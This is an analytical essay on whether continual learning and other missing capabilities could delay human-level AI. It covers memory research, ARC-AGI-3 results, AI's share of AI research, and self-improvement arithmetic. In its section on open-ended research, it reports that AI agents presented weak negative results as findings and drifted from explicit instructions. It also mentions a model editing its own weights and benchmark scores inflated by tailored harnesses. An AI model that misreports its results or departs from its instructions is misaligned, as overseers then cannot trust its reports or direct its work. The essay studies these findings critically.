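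The model also does not account for a missing memory. Voss and Jovanović list long-term memory and real-time continual learning among the essential requirements, and they doubt that language models can meet them with minor improvements. Voss runs a company developing a rival approach, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the cases of Keller and Hawking support the requirement itself, because both kept learning throughout their lives.

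## Which subsystem is missing today, and how near is a solution?

Researchers who expect human-level AI to take a long time disagree about what is missing. They name continual learning most often. Some name an internal model of how the world works, reasoning with symbols, or the ability to generalise from a few examples. A long delay requires at least one of these to be both necessary and far from solved.

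### Why new learning overwrites old

Developers freeze a language model's weights before release. They can't simply leave the training running, because a neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new material. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on sums involving the number two, and as it learned these, it lost the ability to answer the earlier ones.

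A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network computes

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

and its first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The second task is to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone. The network now gets the second task right, but its answer to the first has become 3 + 1 = 4.

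The network could do both tasks correctly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on the two together would find those values. Training on the second task alone doesn't, because the errors on that task contain no information about the first. Larger networks behave similarly. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* points out that networks that forget when they learn two tasks in turn can typically do both well after training on them together.

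The obvious remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. AI companies do this when they update a model, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer. But the process is too slow and expensive to repeat every evening for every customer.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and broad initial training reduce the interference between old and new learning, while Transformer cites some evidence that larger language models forget more.

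### The brain's two memories

People forget things too, but learning Spanish doesn't wipe out their arithmetic. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this by having a fast memory and a slow one. The hippocampus records an event immediately, in a pattern that overlaps little with others. The neocortex changes slowly, as the hippocampus replays recent events to it, mixed in with older material.

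Researchers tested the idea on a network that had learned facts about birds and fish. When they taught it only about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed facts about the penguin into continued lessons about the other animals, the network learned about the penguin more slowly but with little damage to what it already knew.

The theory fits H.M.'s amnesia and also describes what language models lack. They can take in a long document at once, and their weights hold an enormous amount of knowledge, but according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no pathway connects the two.

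The general remedy was therefore published three decades ago, which somewhat weakens the view that continual learning requires a new idea. It may need a practical version of an old idea, as computer vision did in 1990.

### Why the gap matters for ordinary jobs

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models for production work such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting, but the models didn't improve from one session to the next. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraph, its next suggestions were better, but only until the session ended.

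Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however carefully the teacher revises the notes. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

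The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words. A law firm's rule about indemnity clauses fits in a sentence, and Patel accepts that written summaries work better in software engineering, where most of the work is text. But many jobs are full of small skills that nobody has written down. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a system to do this would be easy. Patel replies that human workers just pick up such skills, so it wouldn't be worth building a separate training process for each task and each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

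Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks Patel is describing a difference of degree. He says people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and updating from a few examples. Reinforcement learning could do the same for a machine, but current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Both abilities are improving. Greenblatt also suspects that some extra training would fix the models' failures on Patel's podcast tasks, and that in most useful work they fail for other reasons, such as confusion.

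Patel, one of the best-known proponents of the view that continual learning is the bottleneck, expects it to last about a decade, not fifty years. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December he expected companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026 and to take another five to ten years to reach human level.

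### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Learning to predict text that people wrote is a form of imitation. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitating people, however well, won't give a model their ability to keep learning throughout their lives.

Byrnes imagines a transformer watching another program learn the video game Breakout. The second program starts with random weights and improves by changing them over a million rounds of practice. The transformer trains on the whole record, and then its developers freeze its weights. It may be able to imitate a beginner or an expert, but to imitate the improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing its own weights. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning program will know after millions of steps is to run it.

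The same limit would apply to a frozen model that imitates a person. Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks to read in a session. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before producing each word. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. The frozen model would have to work out what a matrix is again for every word, whereas a student who has learned this can start from there the next day.

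One commenter replied that the model can write down what it has worked out, and this text then enters the first layer as a new starting point. Training could also reward a model for writing explanations that it can easily use. Byrnes answered that such notes are like more pages of a textbook, which don't help a reader who lacks the concepts in them. Nobody has run the experiment, so it is hard to say who is right. The argument about layers is strongest for a field with many concepts that build on one another. Most jobs probably require fewer concepts that are absent from the training data.

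Byrnes's argument, if correct, counts against the hope that continual learning will appear by itself in a model whose weights are frozen, but not against the methods researchers are now trying. He expects somebody to invent true continual learning sooner or later, as a program that changes the weights, and he warns readers not to infer that language models can't lead to superintelligence.

### The case that a solution is near

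Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". He argued that models already learn within a session, and that developers might train them to do that better or update their weights during the session. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both know about unpublished research, but their company benefits when people expect rapid progress. Karpathy, who doesn't work for such a company and thinks AGI is about a decade away, still put the solution only "three or four or five" big papers away, according to Transformer.

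Khoja and Hiscott give the most detailed version of the optimistic case. They sort the remaining gaps by the size of the advance each requires. Some need only routine research and engineering. Others need a "standard breakthrough", about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, or a change as large as the transformer.

| Gap, as of October 2025 | Evidence | Advance they expect it to need |
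|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial test, GPT-4o 43.8%, people 88.9% | Routine work |
| Memory for spatial layout | GPT-5 scored 59.7%, GPT-4o 38.8%, people more than either | Routine work |
| Intuitive physics | The best models barely beat chance at telling possible videos from impossible ones | Routine work |
| Recalling facts without inventing them | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% of hard questions, Claude models to far fewer | Routine work |
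| Lasting memory | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

The evidence is good where scores were already rising. It is weak for intuitive physics, where the score was near chance and so there is no trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott say only that a large improvement there wouldn't surprise them. They admit that the timing is most uncertain for lasting memory.

Both sides cite the first reasoning model as a precedent. Khoja and Hiscott say it shows that one breakthrough can fill a large gap. Patel points out that training a model on checkable maths and coding problems seems like a simple idea, yet by his count it took two years from the launch of GPT-4 to produce that model. He infers that harder problems will take much longer. But if a standard breakthrough takes two years and lasting memory takes three times as long, the delay would be six years rather than decades.

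Khoja's forecast for AGI was 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. If 2028 passes without success, these figures imply that the chance of success in the next two years is

(80% − 50%) ÷ (100% − 50%) = 60%

so failure until then would barely reduce his confidence. Patel expects the chance per year to fall sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep quadrupling the compute they use for training every year. A very long delay is much easier to imagine on Patel's view, even though the two men's middle estimates are only a few years apart.

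### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The cheapest method in wide use is the small add-on module. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a correction to them, which it builds from two thin tables of numbers. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an adapter eight numbers wide needs

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers

instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Because the original weights don't change, removing the adapter restores the old model. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend recipes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

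Training an adapter takes time. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a method called Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and writes the adapter immediately. When a commenter raised it as a counterexample, Byrnes said it didn't qualify as real continual learning. He wants a system that can keep building on what it has learned and work out things nobody has shown it.

Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, changes some weights while the system is in use. It adds a small memory network to the main model. As text comes in, the memory network tries to predict certain features of it from others, and a large error counts as a surprise. Leaving out a term that carries over earlier surprises, each update is

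new weights = (1 − f) × old weights − r × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it makes the error smaller. The rate r controls how quickly the memory network learns, and f controls how quickly it forgets. Ordinary training determines the rules for choosing both.

The same researchers followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning and a model called Hope, in which different blocks of weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt to new text and slow ones hold older knowledge, much as in the 1995 theory of the brain. They tested this by teaching a model Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. A standard model that learned within its context window lost much of the first language after learning the second. A model with three speeds of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

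Other methods turn what a model learns in a session into lasting changes. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of a model gets a task with an expert's example, and a second copy gets only the task. Training pushes the second copy's answers towards the first's, so that it can eventually do the task without the example. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) keeps task-specific lessons in text and lets the weights change more slowly. This method needed as little as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning alone did, and the model drifted up to 70% less from its original behaviour.

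In November 2026, researchers at Illinois and five other American universities reported that a model had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model could test each edit on practice problems before deciding whether to submit it. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

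| System | Test | Result | Size in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | Combining facts scattered through 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) | Above 90%, after training for the task | Up to 0.76 billion |
| Hope | The same kind of test, with 10 million tokens | Above 90%, after training for the task | Up to 1.3 billion |
| Hope's memory in an existing model | Two new languages, one after the other | Nearly as good as learning one | 8 billion |
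| Illinois self-editing | 490 new maths problems | 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session | 27 billion |

Outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion weights, more than 500 times as many as the largest Hope model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He said a human-level learner would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. None of the tests in the table requires that. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his method was enough.

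A method that works in a laboratory may also take a while to reach customers. One frozen model can serve thousands of people at once from the same chips, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains, and giving each customer different weights loses much of that efficiency. Safety is another reason for companies to wait, because users could teach a model bad behaviour, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may not apply to a model that keeps changing.

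Douglas's prediction had apparently not come true by December 2026. The Illinois result, one of the newest in the field, covered only maths and one family of models, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Every session also started again from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated. In Epoch AI's board-game test, the gains came from notes and summaries. A company could have a better method that it hasn't published, and "satisfying" is a vague standard, but none of these results amounts to a system that learns a job over several months. The prediction was for a single year, though, so its failure is very weak evidence about whether the problem will take five years or fifty.

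### Other candidates

Yann LeCun, whose network read handwritten digits in 1989, thinks current systems lack a world model, which predicts how the world will change and what effect an action would have. The near-chance scores on impossible videos support his view. But researchers are making progress. In November 2026, Google released Genie 4, which generates simulated 3D environments where robots and software can practise, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A convincing simulation can still get the physics wrong. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model, which LeCun helped to develop, that adjusts during planning when something behaves unexpectedly, such as an object that is lighter than expected. This is a form of continual learning, so the lack of a world model and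 the lack of continual learning may have a common solution.

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, while playing unfamiliar games, the model wrote notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules and the order of planned moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", but said the key question was how robust the ability is. If symbolic reasoning was a missing subsystem, it is now at least partly present. Outsiders don't know how Astra works, so they can't tell whether OpenAI built the ability in or it came from general training. Only if it came from general training would it show that progress elsewhere had produced the missing subsystem.

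Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control with little practice, while a robot's software may need recordings from a thousand homes. Greenblatt expected training runs to soon use more than 3,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, which supports Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms. Poor generalization may be the deepest gap, because lasting memory would be of limited use to an office worker who needed a thousand corrections to learn each task.

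These candidates overlap so much that counting them as four separate obstacles would exaggerate the chance of a long delay. But the list may be incomplete. Patel expects companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, after which people will discover that something else is missing, as they did after models learned to reason.

### What ARC-AGI-3 shows

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The results suggested that AI models lacked the ability to learn an unfamiliar environment.

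The test rewards efficiency. At its launch, the score for each level was

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needed twice as many actions got 25%, so a moderate gain in efficiency could raise the score a great deal.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the official harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Settings from the model's developer can preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The July scores in the table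 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 4.8 score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% (first reported as 0.37%) | – |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
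| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard scores are the fair ones to compare over time, and they rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Even these aren't strictly comparable, because around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize reworded its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward.

A benchmark score can rise even if the ability it is meant to measure doesn't improve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Patel quotes a broader complaint from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that companies spend billions of dollars on experts who write examples targeting the abilities that benchmarks measure. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders can't check.

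Memorising particular games can't explain Astra's result, though, because ARC Prize scored it on unpublished games. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even on games that machines could solve. So Astra very probably has the ability the test was designed to measure, at least for small games with fixed rules and a definite goal.

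The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that memory was part of the problem. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and no extra reasoning. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with the most reasoning. Keeping its earlier thoughts mattered more than thinking longer. Some of what looked like an inability to learn new environments was probably forgetting within a single game.

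ARC-AGI-3 is one of the quick successes that people tend to leave out when they argue for a long delay. But it may also resemble the plain blocks of 1970, which machines handled decades before ordinary photographs. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world and that Astra's result doesn't make it AGI. The games also don't test lasting memory, and Astra's weights stay the same from one game to the next.

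## Could AI that lacks the subsystem work around it or help to find it?

GPT-6 Astra mastered the games in ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights, because OpenAI's settings preserved its earlier reasoning. If developers can extend this method from one small game to a year of work, the lack of lasting memory might not delay human-level AI. Otherwise, AI might still shorten the delay by doing some of the research on lasting memory.

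### Substitutes for memory

The simplest substitute for lasting memory is a long context window. Software puts old conversations, manuals and drafts into the window, and the model processes them again each time. A standard transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so n tokens take about n²/2 comparisons, and a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as many. Engineers have found designs that need less computation, but they are usually somewhat less accurate.

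Even a very large window is small compared with a job. Suppose an office worker reads and hears 50,000 words a day, or about 67,000 tokens. A window of one million tokens would fill up in

1,000,000 ÷ 67,000 ≈ 15 working days

and someone three weeks into a job is still finding out where things are.

Written notes take up much less room. The model saves what seems worth keeping and reads the file at the start of the next session. But some skills are hard to put in writing, as Patel's saxophone lesson illustrates, and the model has to guess which details will matter later.

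Retrieval avoids some of the guessing, because the system can store everything. Software cuts the stored documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages with the most similar numbers and copies them into the context window. But a useful passage may not resemble the question. If late deliveries nearly bankrupted a client two years ago, a senior lawyer remembers it when she reads the client's new supply contract, but a search for similar contracts may miss the email that mentioned it.

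Ali Modarressi and colleagues measured a related weakness in 2025 with a test called NoLiMa. They hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, the sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who had been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what its context window could hold. Most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores. Newer models probably do better, but window size is a poor guide to how much of the window a model can use.

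The 2026 game results also suggest that the substitutes are good at keeping a model on track for hours but, so far, much less good at making it better at its job. Preserving earlier thoughts helped Astra a great deal within a single game. Notes and summaries helped much less in Epoch AI's board game, where lessons had to carry over from one playthrough to the next.

### Does it matter whether the memory is real?

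Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to cover for a serious weakness. In their view, long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. They think retrieval hides two problems: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no record of its own experience that it can keep updating. People who mistake such a system for a generally capable one will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

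The obvious reply is that only results matter. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people, using the imaginary case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman named Inga remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it counts as part of his mind. An employer has even less reason to care whether a machine stores its knowledge internally or looks it up elsewhere.

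That reply is right in principle, but it doesn't answer the practical complaint, because an address is just the kind of thing a notebook is good for. The case of J.C., a law student left severely amnesic by a brain haemorrhage, shows what notes can and can't do. In 1997 the psychologist Barbara Wilson and colleagues described how he had built up a system of diaries, notes and alarms over about ten years. He came to live alone and earn his living restoring furniture, which is far more independence than H.M. ever had, but he did not become a lawyer. He could also still learn manual skills through practice, which a frozen model can't do.

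Workarounds therefore probably shorten the delay. They may be enough for much office work, where the important information is already in writing. Nobody has yet shown that workarounds are enough for jobs that people learn over months.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic grades AI's role in its own research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

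"Leads" overstates Claude's role, since a person still assigns and supervises the work. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much Claude speeds up the research, because Claude may be leading the quarter of the work that was easiest to hand over.

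OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. It based this judgement on its own measurements. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

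Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a notoriously bad measure of progress. The code also has to be checked, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside the company.

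AI is strongest at research tasks that a computer can score. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten people at speeding up the training of small language models. But an open research question has no known answer to score a model's work against.

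For that reason, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote as if it were a conference submission.

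The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper should be. Poor memory may have contributed to that drift, but poor judgement is enough to explain most of these failures.

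Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a major language conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. They also repeated one of their tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is best read as describing AI in mid-2026.

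The search for lasting memory involves both kinds of work. Researchers can write an automatic test of how much a system remembers some time after it is taught something, and AI agents could then try thousands of designs against that test. But the agents may find a design that passes the test and is no use at work. Someone has to notice this and decide what to try instead, and the agents in the experiment did worst at those tasks.

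The public evidence on this question is thin. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing measurements can't establish how far the automation of AI research has gone or where it is heading. Nearly all the useful information comes from companies that choose what to release.

### What a hundredfold speed-up would do

Suppose AI makes some parts of research much faster and leaves the rest alone. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about processors that applies here too. If p is the share of research time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

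overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole runs

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100) ≈ 9.2 times faster

and a fifty-year search takes about five and a half years. Nearly all of that time goes on the 10% that AI didn't speed up. Making the other 90% infinitely fast would save only another five months or so.

| Share of research that runs 100 times faster | Overall speed-up | Length of a fifty-year search |
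|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 37 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 25 years |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 5.5 years |
| 99% | 50 times | 1 year |

The 26% row uses Anthropic's figure only as an illustration, because AI can lead a task without doing it 100 times faster. The 50% row shows what happens if half of the research needs the subsystem that AI lacks. A good researcher spends months learning which results to distrust and which ideas have quietly failed. If finding a method of lasting learning takes that kind of experience, AI without lasting memory can't gain it, and people have to do that half of the research at their own speed.

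Nobody has measured the share, and it makes an enormous difference. The sums also depend on some convenient assumptions. Fifty years has to be how long the search would take with today's researchers and no help from AI. The fast and slow steps have to follow one another, so that neither can go on while the other waits. And the help has to begin immediately and at full strength. If it begins only after ten years, the 90% case becomes

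10 + 40 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 14 years

so the date when AI becomes really useful to researchers can matter more than how fast it eventually makes them.

Some of the errors make the estimates too long. A company can move people from the work that AI has taken over to the work that it can't do. This helps if the slow part consists of many separate problems, but ten people studying one puzzling result won't understand it ten times sooner. Other errors make the estimates too short, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait a week for a week-long training run, although she may choose a better run.

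### Could the speed-up feed itself?

Amdahl's formula treats the speed-up as fixed. In practice, better AI may speed up research, and the research may produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

a × b × c > 1

where a is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, b is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They put a at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if b is above

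1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so a lab would have to gain that much by switching from 4.7 to 4.8.

The current gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic had in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

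4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

If it has only doubled, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4%. Both figures are below 15%, though the gain per point has probably been rising. These numbers are very rough because companies have not published how much they spend on running AI for research, and Cunningham and colleagues had to assume that this part of the budget was still small.

AI that falls short of the threshold could still help the search. A single, permanent doubling of research speed would cut a fifty-year search to twenty-five years.

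The loop could also accelerate without leading to the missing subsystem. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will raise benchmark scores while remaining less effective at making major breakthroughs, such as methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments. They add that an agent trying to raise a score might instead discover a way to learn from few examples and to update its weights while in use.

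Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, and he doubts that language models will find it. He thinks they will remain useful tools for researchers, like search engines and programming libraries. The rejected papers support his view up to mid-2026. But for a fifty-year delay, AI would have to stay bad at the slow part of research for decades. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to doubt that, even with all its caveats.

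### When the last piece arrives

The first version of a subsystem is usually crude, and machine vision took about 45 years to progress from handling plain blocks to ImageNet. But the last subsystem might develop much faster, because everything it has to work with will already be in place.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the speed of progress as a ratio:

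rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

He argued that the difficulty may be very low at the end if a single insight has long eluded programmers. Once they find it, AI could jump from below human level to far above it. For example, a system might write better code than any programmer and have more medical knowledge than any doctor, but forget everything overnight. Unlike an average new employee, that system, once given a lasting memory, would already have read nearly everything and could now learn the job as well.

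Byrnes applies a bolder version of the argument to an entirely new method that learns more like the brain does. He guesses that once such a method shows any clear sign of leading to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years of work, spread over at most about two years. He also thinks training it might take roughly one gaming graphics card.

Byrnes reasons that language models get a quick start by imitating what people have written. A system that doesn't imitate has to work things out for itself, so it looks unimpressive for most of its development. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the work on such a program goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and very little more is needed to go far beyond it. Developers of a new method could also use a vast supply of existing chips and about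 100,000 neuroscience papers full of details that nobody can use yet.

This forecast depends on intelligence having a fairly simple core. Byrnes infers that it does from the brain's small genetic blueprint and the repeating structure of the cortex. Robin Hanson concluded the opposite from his nine years as an AI researcher. He never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. Most of the benefit came from getting many details right, and he thinks a mind needs thousands of good parts. If he is right, there may be no final insight that makes the rest easy.

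A short online forecast, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, accepts that the brain's learning method is simple enough to fit in a handful of papers, but allows much more time. It predicts that the method will be running at scale less than ten years after publication, and that within another ten a start-up will be able to afford an AI that outdoes the smartest person alive. One commenter put the chance of the first step happening that quickly far below 5%.

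Patel predicts no such jump. He expects continual learning to start weak and improve over years, and compares it to learning within a session, which GPT-3 could already do in 2020 and which developers are still improving. But he has also described how progress could be sudden. Copies of one AI system could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learn, so a system that learned only as well as a person might soon know far more than any person.

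The early methods from 2025 and 2026 look like what Patel predicted, and none has set off rapid progress. Byrnes can fairly answer that these aren't the method he means, but that answer makes his forecast very hard to check until it comes true.

A head start shortens only the time needed to develop the missing idea once someone has found it. If the idea takes forty years to find and ten to develop, cutting the ten years to two means human-level AI arrives in year 42 instead of year 50. If the idea takes three years to find, the same cut means human-level AI arrives in year 5 instead of year 13.

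## How likely is a delay of fifty years?

The case for a long delay relies on the premise that hard subsystems have taken decades. Machine vision shows that this can happen, but one slow case doesn't provide a probability. To get one, forecasters often use simple rules that turn the age of an unsolved problem into odds. The percentages below come from such rules. They illustrate how much the answer changes when an assumption changes, and they aren't measurements.

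### Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that language models can't become AGI and asks how large the missing breakthrough is. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, so on his view the missing breakthrough is about as large as the transformer. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which may take an advance as large as deep learning.

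The transformer is nine years old, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a state which has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting at least T more. By this rule, there is an even chance of another breakthrough as large as the transformer within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For a breakthrough as large as deep learning, the same odds apply to sixteen years and about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it arrives in the early 2030s.

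His figures follow from a single assumption. Suppose a problem stays open for Z years in total, and that today is a random moment in that period, as likely to fall early as late. The fraction that has already passed, T/Z, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The problem stays open for more than t further years if Z is greater than T + t, which means that T/Z is less than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

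P(more than t further years) = T ÷ (T + t)

With T = 9 and t = 3, this gives 9/12, or a 75% chance that the problem is still open after three years. Alexander's figure is the remaining 25%, the chance that it is solved within that time.

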